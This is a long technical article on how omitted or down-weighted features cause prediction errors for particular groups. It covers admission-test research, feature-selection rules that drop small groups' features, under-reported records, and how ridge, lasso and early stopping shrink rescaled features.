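The proofs assume linear relationships and noise that is independent of everything else, but real data rarely satisfy these assumptions. Khani and Liang therefore ran experiments on three datasets, using two groupings for one of them. They standardised the features and outcomes to a standard deviation of 1 and averaged results over 100 random splits into training and test data.

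| Data | Records | Outcome | Groups | Difference in average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Violent crime rate | Larger or smaller share of white residents (50% / 50%) | 1.10 |
| Law school | 20,798 students | Final grade average | White or non-white (86% / 14%) | 0.87 |
| Law school | 20,798 students | Final grade average | Sex (56% / 44%) | 0.005 |
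| Secondary school in Portugal | 649 pupils | Final grade | Sex (59% / 41%) | 0.26 |

One experiment added equal noise to every feature except the group attribute, and overall error rose steadily. Another removed features one after another in random order, by adding noise with a standard deviation 100 times that of the feature. Overall error then rose in jumps that depended on how important each feature was. Both education datasets include earlier grades, which are strongly correlated with final grades, so the results depended heavily on when the earlier grades were removed.

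Without the group attribute, the difference in average residuals grew as features were removed in every case except law students grouped by sex, where the two groups were nearly alike to begin with. The last column of the table shows the result when no usable features remain. The model then predicts the overall average for everyone, so the difference in average residuals equals the difference in the groups' average outcomes. It over-predicts for the group with the lower average outcome and under-predicts for the other.

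When the models included the group attribute, the average residuals stayed at zero in both groups. The coefficient on the attribute grew instead, and its size stayed close to the gap between the groups' average residuals in the models without the attribute, which is consistent with the propositions.

Squared errors also behaved much as the theory predicts. In the crime data, one group's squared errors grew faster than the other's as noise increased. Among law students grouped by race, this happened only without the group attribute. White students made up 86% of the sample, so the overall average was close to theirs and far from the minority's. By the formula, removing every feature would make the minority's average squared error about 0.5 higher, compared with an average of 1 for all students. The difference did not grow for either grouping by sex.

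### Evidence from research on test bias

Psychologists studied these errors decades earlier, when they asked whether admission and employment tests predicted equally well for different groups. They call a difference between groups' regression lines differential prediction. In 1971 Robert Linn and Charles Werts warned that measurement error in a test, or leaving out another relevant predictor, could produce such a difference, so a difference did not prove that the test itself was at fault.

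Reilly (1973), in *A Note on Minority Group Test Bias Studies*, showed that groups with different average scores should have different regression lines even when a test predicts scores on a parallel form, another version that measures the same thing equally well. Suppose two groups average 70 and 60, and 80% of the variance within each group reflects ability while the rest is luck. Someone from the first group who scores 70 should average 70 on the second version. Someone from the second group with the same score should average only 68, because a score ten points above the group's average probably owes something to luck. A single line for both groups therefore over-predicts the lower-scoring group's results.

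This may account for some of the over-prediction that researchers have found for Black students. *Test fairness* (Camilli, 2006) cites Young's 2001 review of 49 studies on college admission tests. For most Black and Hispanic students, the tests over-predicted first-year grades by about 0.11 points on a four-point scale. They under-predicted women's grades by 0.05 to 0.06 points. Noise in the test can't easily explain the result for women. It would cause under-prediction only for a group with above-average scores, and women have usually averaged slightly lower than men on the SAT.

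Sackett, Laczo and Lippe (2003), in *Differential prediction and the use of multiple predictors*, measured how much an omitted variable can change conclusions about test bias. They used data from Project A, a US Army research programme on selecting soldiers, to check whether personality measures predicted performance differently by race. The usual method regresses performance on the personality score, the group attribute and the interaction between score and attribute. A nonzero coefficient on the attribute means that the groups' regression lines have different intercepts, and a nonzero coefficient on the interaction means that they have different slopes.

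Sackett and colleagues applied this method to 79 combinations of a personality measure and a performance measure, and found different intercepts in 45 and different slopes in 7. When they added a measure of general ability from the military's entrance test, the conclusion about the intercept changed in 32 cases and the one about the slope changed in 3.

The right regression depends on how the army selects soldiers. If it used personality scores alone, the errors caused by leaving out ability scores would affect actual applicants. If it uses both personality and ability scores, a regression on personality alone doesn't reflect how it selects them. An audit of group errors should therefore include the same features as the model in use.

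The under-prediction of women's grades is probably the best-studied example of an omission that affects one group. One possible cause is the omission of conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes dependability and persistence. It satisfies both conditions in the group-error formula if it raises grades and if women are more conscientious than men with the same test scores. With equal numbers of men and women, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the trait would be enough to under-predict women's grades by 0.05 points if each standard deviation raised grades by 0.25 points. A smaller difference or effect would explain only part of the error.

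*Why Do Standardized Tests Underpredict Women's Academic Performance* tested this explanation in three samples of students. The researchers calculated each student's residual, the actual grade average minus the one predicted from the SAT. Women had higher residuals and were more conscientious than men, and conscientious students of either sex tended to do better than their SAT scores predicted. Conscientiousness explained some but not all of the underprediction.

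Keiser, Sackett and colleagues (2016), in *Why Women Perform Better in College Than Admission Scores Would Predict*, used the ACT, an admission test, to predict students' results in a single large course. They separated exam and quiz scores from points for discussion and extra credit, which depend more on effort. The ACT under-predicted women's points for discussion and extra credit, but not their exam and quiz scores.

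This is stronger evidence than a correlation between conscientiousness and grades, because the students and the test were the same and the ACT under-predicted women's results only where effort counted most. It also means that a group error depends on the choice of outcome as well as features. If the instructors had graded only on exams and quizzes, the ACT would not have under-predicted women's results in that course, even with conscientiousness missing from the model.

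A second study by Keiser and colleagues tested another possible omitted variable, the difficulty of students' courses. If women more often take leniently graded courses, their grade averages will exceed what the SAT predicts. The gender coefficient shrank modestly when the model included an index of each course's difficulty, but it did not shrink when the model included the average aptitude of the students in each course. Course choice therefore seems to be a small part of the explanation.

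Heidi Keiser, the lead author, told the news site MinnPost (2016) that conscientiousness is "not the type of thing that's measured by admission tests". Admissions based on these tests can still be unfair to women, even if the tests measure academic skills equally well for both sexes. A college that ignores conscientiousness may reject women with borderline scores in favor of men who will earn lower grades. The British Psychological Society, in its digest of the research, likewise suggested that the tests may work reasonably well but cover only part of what university requires.

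A later study of 5,400 students, *Personality Aspects and the Underprediction of Women's Academic Performance*, again found that leaving out personality contributed to the error. It also divided each of the five broad personality traits into two narrower aspects and found differences between men and women that the broad traits had hidden. If women score higher on one aspect of a trait and men on the other, their overall scores may be equal. A model that includes only the overall score could still under-predict women's grades if the aspect on which women score higher is the one that matters for grades.

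## How feature selection drops what matters to a smaller group

Admission tests under-predict women's grades partly because colleges have no measure of conscientiousness to add to the model. In other cases, the analyst has a useful feature but deletes it during preprocessing, which can cause exclusion bias. Small groups are especially vulnerable because most rules for removing features are based on how useful each feature is in the pooled data.

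### How people use the term

The term "exclusion bias" appears mainly in guides for practitioners. TELUS Digital's *7 types of data bias in machine learning* describes the usual case as "deleting valuable data thought to be unimportant". John-Mathews (2021), in *Where do biases in ML come from?*, gives the example of a company that predicts how much its customers will spend. Since 98% of them are American and the rest Canadian, the analyst deletes the location column as irrelevant, but the Canadians spend twice as much. If Americans spend $100 on average and Canadians $200, a model with no other useful features would predict the overall average of $102 for everyone. On average, that is $2 too high for Americans and $98 too low for Canadians.

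John-Mathews treats exclusion bias as another name for omitted-variable bias, citing *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019). Mehrabi and colleagues define omitted-variable bias as occurring when a model lacks one or more important variables. In their example, a company's model fails to predict that customers will cancel their subscriptions because a new competitor has started to offer the same service at half the price. The competitor had not yet entered the market when the company built its model, so the variable was missing without anyone having deleted it.

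Mehrabi and colleagues cite Clarke and Mustard, who wrote about errors in coefficients, but illustrate omitted-variable bias with an example about errors in predictions. This change of meaning has caused at least one mistake. Barr and colleagues cite Mustard as finding that models underestimated reoffending by as much as 50% when they left out conviction rates and time served. Mustard had studied how much arrests reduce crime, and the 50% applied to that effect.

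Barr and colleagues also state that an ISO/IEC technical report covers omitted-variable bias. None of the headings in ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) contains that term or "exclusion bias", but several clauses describe the problem. According to one, encoding and feature selection can introduce bias. Another, called "Informativeness", covers cases where some features are highly informative about one group and different features about another. A model that uses only one set of features can then be biased against the group whose outcomes are harder to learn from that set.

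Other authors use different names, or the same name for different things. Hellström and colleagues proposed "specification bias" for bias in the choice of features and outcomes. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle*, a 2020 preprint, uses "exclusion bias" for deleting important data, failing to delete outliers, and leaving recent migrants out of a study. The first two uses are almost opposites, and the third is about people instead of features.

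### Deleted features, absent people and unrecorded facts

These problems need different solutions. Omitted-variable bias is an error in a coefficient. As the tutoring example showed, omitted-variable bias and group error can each occur without the other.

Exclusion bias comes from missing columns in a dataset, unlike the missing rows that result from leaving people out of a sample. Recruiting more Canadian customers would not help the company above as long as it deletes their location.

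A missing feature is harder to deal with if it was never collected than if it was deleted. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses "omitted variable bias" for datasets that lack a relevant variable. An analyst can test for exclusion bias by restoring the deleted column and comparing each group's errors, but cannot run that test on data that were never collected. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that tuning a model on the recorded variables cannot show that they include everything necessary. Someone has to know the job to judge whether a hiring assessment leaves out something important, such as how managers supervise staff or allocate tasks.

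### Rare values and rare categories

The simplest selection rules delete columns that hardly vary. For a column of zeros and ones, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of ones. Suppose 5% of a college's applicants come from abroad, and a fifth of those hold a qualification that no domestic applicant has. The column for this qualification equals one for 1% of applicants, so its variance is 0.0099. A rule that deletes columns with a variance below 0.01 would remove it, even though a fifth of the foreign applicants hold the qualification.

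Prevalence rules select features by how many people have them. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) removed every feature for which fewer than 10 people in the training data had a value other than the most common one. It also removed variables that the survey had collected in fewer than 18 cities.

Coefficient estimates for rare features are imprecise, which is a good reason to require a minimum number of people with a feature, but not a minimum percentage. If k people have a feature, the standard error of its coefficient is roughly the standard deviation of the residuals divided by √k. With 10 people, that is about a third of a standard deviation, which is too imprecise for most purposes. In a dataset of 100,000 records, a 1% threshold would drop a feature that 999 people have, although the standard error of its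 coefficient would be only about 0.03 standard deviations.

Even requiring a feature to apply to a minimum number of people is a stricter test for small groups. Suppose the minimum is ten people in a sample of 1,000. A feature found only in a group of 50 must apply to 20% of that group, while a feature found only among the other 950 must apply to about 1% of them.

Merging rare categories keeps the people in the data but gives them all the same value for that feature. A model without other useful features then predicts the merged categories' average outcome for everyone in them. Suppose 30 students from one type of school have an average first-year GPA of 2.6, and 10 from another type have an average of 3.4. If the college combines both types as "other", the model predicts 2.8 for all 40 students, which is 0.2 too high on average for the 30 and 0.6 too low for the 10. When two groups with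 different averages are merged this way, the smaller one has the larger average error because it has less influence on the combined average.

*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI systems* (2022) lists the division of gender and ethnic categories as a preprocessing choice that can introduce discriminatory patterns. Combining numerical features can cause similar problems. ISO/IEC give the example of replacing height and weight with body mass index, which can be unfair to weightlifters and sumo wrestlers. The same weight means something different for them than for other people, and a model given only the index can't distinguish the two groups.

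### Cut-offs for missing values

Many analysts delete a column if too many of its values are blank. Suppose group B makes up 10% of the records, and a feature is available for 95% of B but only 20% of everyone else. The column is then 72.5% blank, so a rule that deletes any column more than half blank would remove it, even though it is almost complete for B. A feature available for everyone except B would stay, because only 10% of its column is blank. Applying one cut-off to all the records together therefore tends to keep features that are mostly complete for the majority, even if they contain nothing about the minority.

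ISO/IEC note that medical histories are often less complete for groups that receive more fragmented care. They also warn that if values are missing more often in some groups, deleting or filling in the blanks can cause bias that model testing would not normally detect. Testing usually applies the same preprocessing to the test data, so a column deleted from the training data is missing there too.

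Deleting an incomplete column can also be reasonable. *ITU-DESC* (2026) developed a dementia risk score using data on 501,936 people from UK Biobank, a large health study. Only some participants returned for repeat assessments, so the developers discarded all columns from those visits. This and other steps reduced the original 32,612 columns to 7,977 candidate features. Discarding the later visits probably did little harm, because a score calculated at the first assessment could not use later measurements.

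### A feature that matters in only one group

Filters that rank features by their correlation with the outcome usually do so in the pooled data. Suppose a university wants to predict the exam results of 500 students. It knows each student's entrance score, x, and the reliability of the bus service near their home, w. Fifty of the students, group B, travel by bus, and the other 450, group A, live close enough to walk. Bus reliability affects results only in B:

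- in group A, y = x + e
- in group B, y = x + w + e

Here e is random noise, and x, w and e are unrelated to each other. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups.

Within group B, the covariance of w and y is 1 and the variance of y is 3, so their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. With 50 students, this gives a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of about 4.9, well above the usual threshold of 2. In the pooled data, the covariance is only 0.1, because w has no effect for 90% of students. The variance of y is 2.1, so the correlation is 0.1/√2.1, or about 0.07. The t-statistic is about 1.5, which is below the threshold, so a typical analysis would drop w.

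If the analyst keeps w in an additive model, w has the same coefficient for everyone, and least squares sets it to 0.1, the average effect over all students. An interaction allows the coefficient to be 0 in A and 1 in B. The table shows the average squared errors, assuming the university knows the best coefficients exactly.

| Model | Squared error in A | Squared error in B | Squared error overall |
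|---|---|---|---|
| Without w | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| With w, same coefficient for everyone | 1.01 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| With w and an interaction with group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Keeping w in an additive model removes only 19% of the avoidable squared error in B. In general, if B's share of the students is p, the additive model removes 1 − (1 − p)² of that error, which is about 4% when B is 2% of the students. Keeping a feature is therefore not enough if the model cannot use it differently for different groups.

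With 5,000 students, the pooled t-statistic would be about 4.9 and w would easily pass the test, but B's squared error in the additive model would still be 1.81.

Dropping w also lowers average accuracy. Suppose another feature affects every student's result with a coefficient of 0.15. It would rank above w because its covariance with the results is 0.15, compared with 0.1 for w. But it can reduce the overall squared error by only about 0.02, while w with an interaction reduces it by 0.10. The university can therefore help the minority without reducing accuracy for the majority if it uses a selection method that allows for different effects in different groups.

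An audit of average residuals would miss the problem, because they are zero in both groups under all three models.

### Redundancy filters, the lasso and principal components

Analysts also delete features that seem redundant. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 or higher, for example, they may keep only one. But two features that are identical for 90% of people and unrelated for the other 10% have a pooled correlation of 0.9, if their averages and variances are the same in both groups. For the 10%, deleting one feature removes information that the other does not contain.

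The lasso has the same weakness as correlation ranking. When features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, it reduces the size of every pooled coefficient by a fixed amount and sets any coefficient smaller than that amount to zero. A penalty that takes off 0.1 would therefore delete w from the exam model but only reduce the coefficient on the entrance score from 1 to 0.9. ISO/IEC nevertheless list the lasso among methods for finding how much each feature contributes to a model's bias, along with a method that picks features strongly correlated with the outcome but not with each other. They add that such methods are not always suitable for detecting bias. A feature may rank low in either method only because it matters to few people.

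Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original features with fewer weighted combinations, called components, which preserve as much of the features' total variance as possible. It does not use the outcome. If a feature has a variance of 1 in a group that makes up 10% of the data and does not vary elsewhere, its pooled variance is about 0.1, so PCA is likely to discard it unless the analyst rescales it first.

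In *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018), Samira Samadi and colleagues showed that PCA compressed photographs of women's faces less accurately than men's, even with equal numbers of each. They proposed "fair PCA", which compares each group's loss of accuracy with the smallest loss possible for that group alone, and minimizes the larger difference. With two groups, their method needed at most one extra component. Fair PCA protects a group's features from poor compression, but it does not guarantee that the components it keeps predict the outcome well.

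### A prevalence threshold on synthetic people

Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, measured how much of each group's information a prevalence threshold removes. They propose that people affected by a decision, or someone who knows them well, should first list the characteristics they consider relevant. An analyst can then check what share of each person's list the model uses, which Elstner and Potthast call coverage.

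Elstner and Potthast tested this on 400 synthetic people in four groups, with 570 possible features. Of these, 150 were common in every group, 120 were specific to one group, and 300 were mostly rare individual characteristics. The typical person had 29 features. They deleted every feature that fewer than 2% of people had and trained a logistic regression on the remaining features, about 240.

| Group size | Average share of a person's features kept | Accuracy of predictions |
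|---|---|---|
| 237 | 93.5% | 0.734 |
| 98 | 93.9% | 0.633 |
| 43 | 88.0% | 0.814 |
| 22 | 70.8% | 0.727 |

Coverage differs because the 2% threshold applies to all 400 people, so a feature must occur in at least eight of them to reach it. A feature specific to the smallest group must therefore occur in eight of its 22 members (36%), while one specific to the largest group needs just over 3%. A threshold of 10% reduced coverage in the worst-covered group to 54%, compared with 70% on average.

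Accuracy did not rise with coverage. It was almost the same in the largest and smallest groups (0.734 and 0.727) and lowest in the group with the highest coverage. But the smallest group had only 22 people, 16 of them predicted correctly, so the margin of error for its accuracy is almost 20 percentage points either way. That is too wide to show that the deleted features were useless. It is also uncertain whether the threshold helped, since overall accuracy was 0.717 ± 0.046 with it and 0.688 without it.

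The experiment therefore shows unequal coverage but not unequal accuracy. Elstner and Potthast designed the synthetic groups to have their own features, so the experiment also can't show how often real groups differ in this way. They acknowledge that people may not know which of their characteristics are predictive, and that some people can describe themselves better than others.

Coverage can still reveal problems that accuracy on existing data does not. Of 100 new synthetic people, 79 had at least one feature that nobody in the training data had. The model covered two of the new people especially poorly, and both belonged to the smallest group. Elstner and Potthast suggest that a human review such cases. They also recommend that institutions set a minimum coverage and publish both the list of deleted features and the coverage of the worst-covered group.

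### Features recorded for only one group

Sometimes a feature stays in the data but its values are wrong for one group. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) studied this problem in American government records in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*. Agencies often have medical claims for people with public health insurance, such as Medicaid, but not for people with private insurance. Someone who received mental health treatment through a private insurer may therefore have a zero in the treatment column, just like someone who received none. Cut-offs for missing values do not detect this, because the column has no blanks.

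Khani and Liang treated deletion as infinite noise, which removes a feature for everyone. Under-reporting removes it only for some people, and usually more often in one group. Akpinar and colleagues proved that when the true values have the same distribution in both groups, under-reporting pulls the feature's coefficient towards zero. For a single feature, their model implies that the true coefficient is multiplied by

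σ² / (σ² + (1 − m)μ²),

where μ and σ² are the feature's true average and variance and m is the share of values that the agency records. If people average four doctor visits a year with a standard deviation of four, and half the values turn into zeros, the coefficient falls to two-thirds of its true value. With several features, some of the lost weight moves to correlated features, much as in omitted-variable bias.

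Agencies often use such models to select the people with the highest predicted risk, for example to audit their taxes. A group with many false zeros usually has predictions closer to the average, so fewer of its members exceed a high threshold and more people from the other group are selected instead. Akpinar and colleagues showed that the opposite can happen if the under-reported feature is negatively correlated with other features that raise the prediction. For example, visits to children's doctors and visits to doctors for adults both indicate poor health, but rarely occur in the same person.

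Tests of the theory used census data from California and records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They kept the real features but generated outcomes from a linear model, then replaced up to 90% of a feature's values in one group with zeros. When education, working hours or previous convictions were under-reported for a group, the model consistently selected fewer people from that group. If the police detect one group's crimes more often, the model will therefore exaggerate that group's risk relative to others.

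Deleting the feature for everyone caused new errors. In the census data, women worked 35.4 hours a week on average and men worked 40.1. Without working hours, the model selected too many women and too few men as high earners, because it could no longer account for women working fewer hours on average. The formula in the previous section predicts this group error.

Akpinar and colleagues also used real outcomes from a US county to predict which newborns the authorities would remove from their families within three years. Compared with a model trained on the data as recorded, a model trained with all behavioural health features set to zero for families without Medicaid selected families with Medicaid about 10% more often. Deleting these features for everyone reversed the effect on families with Medicaid, but the model then selected considerably more Black families when the overall selection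 rate was below about 7%. Deleting the features therefore did not make selection reliably fairer, whether selection brings a benefit, such as an offer of help, or a burden, such as an investigation.

Two other common methods also failed. Replacing every zero with an estimate overwrote many true zeros, and in the COMPAS data it led to selecting too many people from the group with under-reporting. Training only on people with nonzero values recovered the true coefficients but made the disparity worse when the model was applied to records with false zeros.

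Akpinar and colleagues therefore corrected training and prediction separately. During training, they reweighted the model's errors to match, on average, those it would make on the true values. When predicting, they replaced each recorded zero with the average true value among people with a recorded zero. Suppose 60% of a group had no treatment, 40% had five sessions, and half the treatment records are missing. Of every 100 people, 80 have a recorded zero, and 20 of these had five sessions, so the replacement value is 1.25. In a group with complete records, the replacement value would be zero.

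In the COMPAS experiment, this considerably reduced the disparity with no visible loss of accuracy. But the method requires an estimate of how much each group's data are under-reported. Akpinar and colleagues estimated this from the data by assuming that under-reporting was random within each group. The assumption was true in their experiment because they created the false zeros themselves, but it may not be true in government records.

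### Selecting features for each group

The most direct remedy for exclusion bias is to run the selection separately in each group and keep every feature selected in at least one. In the exam example, the t-statistic of 4.9 within B would be enough to keep w. The analyst can also add an interaction column that equals w for students in B and zero for everyone else. This column has a pooled correlation of about 0.22 with the results, three times that of w, and including it lets the model weight w differently in each group. Both approaches need the group attribute or a good proxy for it, at least during selection.

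Selecting features separately within each group lets more useless ones through. If an analyst tests 100 useless features in five groups at the 5% significance level, about 23 will pass in at least one group by chance, compared with about five if the groups are pooled. Tests in small groups are also weak. A correlation needs to be at least 0.28 to be significant among 50 people, but only 0.09 among 500. A feature that fails the test in a small group may therefore still matter to that group.

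ISO/IEC also mention training a separate model for each group. This allows every coefficient to differ, but a model for B would have to estimate all of them from 50 students. The entrance score has the same effect in both groups, so a shared model with a few interactions can use all 500 students to estimate it.

Another option is to choose the set of features that minimises the highest group error. In the exam example, this worst-group criterion would favour the model with an interaction, which reduces that error from 2.00 to 1.00. Among additive models, it would still favour keeping w, but the gain would be much smaller. The criterion works badly when one group's outcomes are harder to predict. That group will have the highest error whichever features the analyst chooses, so large improvements for other groups may not affect the choice. Comparing each group's error with the lowest error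 achievable for that group, as fair PCA does for compression, avoids this problem.

Research that combines fairness with feature selection often has a different aim. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, developed a method for datasets that have many features but no group attribute. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group from features that differ between groups.
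2. Regress every feature on these probabilities and keep only the residuals, which contain less information about group membership.
3. Select a small number of these adjusted features and fit a model that limits how strongly its predictions depend on the estimated groups.

Lin and Booth report that this substantially reduced disparities between groups on standard datasets, with only a modest loss of accuracy. They warn that selection can increase disparities if it mainly keeps features that reveal group membership.

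The method makes predictions less dependent on group, but it is not designed to keep the features that a small group needs. In the exam example, bus reliability has the same average in both groups, so the second step would leave it unchanged. The model in the third step gives each feature a single coefficient, so even if the selection kept w, bus users would have a squared error of about 1.81, compared with 1.00 with an interaction term.

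## When scaling a feature down amounts to removing it

A feature can pass every selection rule and still have almost no effect on the predictions. Multiplying a feature by a small number reduces its influence only in some models. In those models, a change of units can harm a group almost as much as deleting the column.

### Models that ignore scale

A change of units, such as recording work in minutes instead of hours, does not affect the predictions of ordinary least squares or the feature's t-statistic. The t-statistic stays the same because the coefficient and its standard error change in the same proportion. If the school switches family income from units of $10,000 to units of $100,000, a coefficient of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 becomes 20 with a standard error of 5. Income would lose information only if the school also rounded the new numbers. Rounded to one decimal place, incomes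 of $36,000 and $44,000 would both become 0.4.

Scaling a feature down doesn't affect standard decision trees either, because they use only the order of its values. A split at $40,000 separates the same families whether that income is recorded as 4 or 0.4. Random forests and boosted trees combine many such trees, so scaling doesn't affect them.

Pinheiro, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, tested 12 scaling methods with 14 algorithms on 16 datasets. Tree ensembles performed about equally well whatever the scaling, but logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks varied considerably. In 216 runs on a dataset of 118 records, *FairPrep* (2019) found that a decision tree gave the same results with and without standardising, while logistic regression could fail to learn a useful model from unscaled features.

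In theory, rescaling a feature does not change the predictions of logistic regression without a penalty, just as it does not change those of least squares. The variation probably comes from penalties, which popular software adds by default, or from stopping training too early.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression minimises the average squared residual plus λ (lambda) times the sum of the squared coefficients. Take a standardised feature z that is uncorrelated with the other features and has a true coefficient of c. If an analyst multiplies z by s, ridge regression chooses the coefficient b that minimises

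(c − bs)² + λb².

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = cs/(s² + λ). Since the model multiplies b by sz, a one-unit increase in z changes the prediction by

bs = c × s²/(s² + λ).

The model therefore keeps a share s²/(s² + λ) of the feature's effect. With λ = 0.1, the share is 91% at s = 1 but only 9% at s = 0.1. To compensate for the smaller scale, the coefficient would have to be ten times larger, which would make its penalty a hundred times larger.

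In the lottery version of the tutoring example, where y = x + 2z, deleting income produced a gap of 2.0 marks between the two groups' average errors. Suppose the standard deviation of income among all pupils is $10,000. If the school records income in units of $10,000, then s = 1 and the ridge model has a gap of 0.18 marks. If it uses units of $100,000, then s = 0.1 and the gap is 1.82 marks. Both models include income, so checking the list of features would not reveal the difference.

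A feature's scale matters only relative to the penalty. If the school made every feature ten times smaller and the penalty a hundred times smaller, the predictions would stay the same. The number of records can matter too, because some software adds the penalty to the total squared error instead of the average. In such software, a penalty of 100 is equivalent to λ = 0.1 with 1,000 records but λ = 0.001 with 100,000. With the larger dataset, the model would keep 91% of income's effect even at s = 0.1.

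When income is correlated with the other features, the share of its effect that the model keeps depends on V, the variance of the part of income that those features do not predict. If the penalty applies to income alone, that share is s²V/(s²V + λ). Each group's error is then its error under deletion multiplied by the share of the effect lost. In the version where parents pay for tutoring, deleting income caused no group error, so down-weighting it causes none either.

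Khani and Liang mention a connection between penalties and feature noise. Here, adding random noise with variance λ to the scaled feature would reduce its coefficient by the same fraction as the penalty does. At s = 0.1, that noise would have ten times the variance of the feature itself.

### The lasso and early stopping

If the lasso minimises half the average squared residual plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, the size of the effect that remains is

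|c| − λ/s,

or zero if this is negative. Scaling a feature down therefore increases the amount that the lasso subtracts, and the lasso removes the feature completely once s is no larger than λ/|c|. Income has a coefficient of 2, so with λ = 0.1 the lasso keeps half its effect at s = 0.1 and none at s = 0.05.

Early stopping has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. In this case, gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, starts with every coefficient at zero and changes the coefficients in small steps that reduce the error. Analysts often stop before the training error reaches its minimum, to prevent overfitting. Scaling a feature by s makes each change in its coefficient s times as large. The model then multiplies that coefficient by a feature that is also s times as large, so the feature's effect grows at a rate proportional to s².

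Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, studied what happens as the steps become infinitely small. In their formula, the share of the effect that the model has learned by time t is

1 − exp(−s²t),

where t corresponds to the number of steps times their size. At t = 10, this is almost 100% for s = 1 but only 10% for s = 0.1. Reaching the same share at s = 0.1 takes a hundred times as long. Larger steps are not a simple solution, because they can make the coefficients of large-scale features overshoot.

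The table shows the gap between the average errors of groups A and B, with λ = 0.1 and t = 10. Deleting income gives a gap of 2.00.

| Scale of income (s) | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 1.95 |

Early stopping and ridge give similar results when t = 1/λ. Ali and colleagues proved that, with this setting, the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024), which analyses steps of realistic size, adds that early stopping brings no benefit if the model already has a large enough ridge penalty. An analyst who uses both may therefore be able to train for longer and avoid the extra down-weighting from early stopping.

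### Distances, clusters and components

A nearest-neighbour model predicts a pupil's mark from the marks of the most similar past pupils. It has no coefficients that could compensate for a smaller scale. Suppose tutoring (x) and income (z) are both standardised, and a pupil with x = 0 and z = 2 will score 4. One past pupil had x = 0.3 and z = 2 and scored 4.3. Another had x = 0 and z = 0 and scored 0. The first is 0.3 units away and the second is 2 units away, so a model that uses only the nearest pupil predicts 4.3. If the school divides income by ten, the second pupil is only 0.2 units away, and the model predicts 0.

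With more records, the model is more likely to find someone who matches on both features, so the problem becomes smaller.

Clustering methods such as k-means, which place each record in the cluster with the nearest centre, have the same weakness. Scaling income by s = 0.1 cuts its weight in the squared distances to a hundredth of the original, so the clusters mostly reflect tutoring.

Principal component analysis depends on scale because it preserves variance. Two standardised, uncorrelated features each account for half of the total. Scaling income by s = 0.1 reduces its share to about 1%, so an analyst who keeps only enough components to preserve 95% of the variance will discard it. Keeping every component and fitting an ordinary regression to them loses no information.

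### How features end up on a small scale

Few analysts multiply a feature by 0.1 on purpose, but min–max scaling can have the same effect. It subtracts the feature's lowest value and then divides by the feature's range. If the highest income is ten standard deviations above the lowest, the scaled feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single very rich family may be enough to make the range that wide.

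The range also tends to grow with sample size, as Larsson and Wallin (2025) point out in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*. The range of a normally distributed feature averages about 5 standard deviations in a sample of 100 and 7.7 in a sample of 10,000. A ridge model with λ = 0.1 would keep about 28% of the feature's effect in the smaller sample but only 14% in the larger one.

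Min–max scaling leaves columns of zeros and ones unchanged, which is a problem for rare features. Suppose 2% of pupils moved school during the year. The column's variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and a ridge model with λ = 0.1 keeps 0.0196/0.1196 of the effect, or 16%. If the column is standardised first, the model keeps 91%.

The lasso subtracts λ divided by the variance from the effect of a 0/1 column. Standardising the column changes this amount to λ divided by the standard deviation, so rare features still lose more than common ones. Larsson and Wallin showed that dividing the column by its variance instead makes the amount the same for both. The table applies their results with λ = 0.1 and uncorrelated features.

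| Share of pupils with the feature | Ridge keeps: 0/1 coding | Ridge keeps: standardised | Lasso subtracts: 0/1 coding | Lasso subtracts: standardised | Lasso subtracts: divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 91% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 47% | 91% | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 16% | 91% | 5.10 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Suppose pupils who moved score 0.5 marks lower than others with the same features. With 0/1 coding, the ridge model over-predicts their marks by 0.41 on average, so the school may overlook pupils who need help. Standardising reduces the error to 0.04. The lasso removes the effect under either method because it subtracts more than 0.5 marks from it, but keeps 0.4 marks of the effect if the analyst divides the column by its variance.

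Larsson and Wallin also simulated 500 records with 1,000 yes-or-no features, 20 of which had real and equally large effects. When they left the features unscaled, the lasso consistently gave a coefficient of zero to a feature with a real effect whose rarer value occurred in 1% of records. Correlations between features did not change this.

In real data on chemical compounds, the five features with the largest lasso coefficients after standardising all got a coefficient of zero when each column was instead divided by its largest absolute value. Larsson and Wallin think such effects are probably widespread. The lasso package glmnet standardises by default, while the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn recommends leaving yes-or-no columns unscaled when most values are zero.

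The interaction columns that help small groups can also lose much of their effect. In the exam example, the interaction column for bus reliability has a variance of 0.1 because it is zero for the 90% of students outside group B. A ridge model with λ = 0.1 therefore keeps half of the column's effect. The average squared error in B is then 1.25, compared with 1.00 without a penalty and 2.00 without the feature. If B were 2% of the students, the model would keep only 17% of the effect and the error in B would be 1.69.

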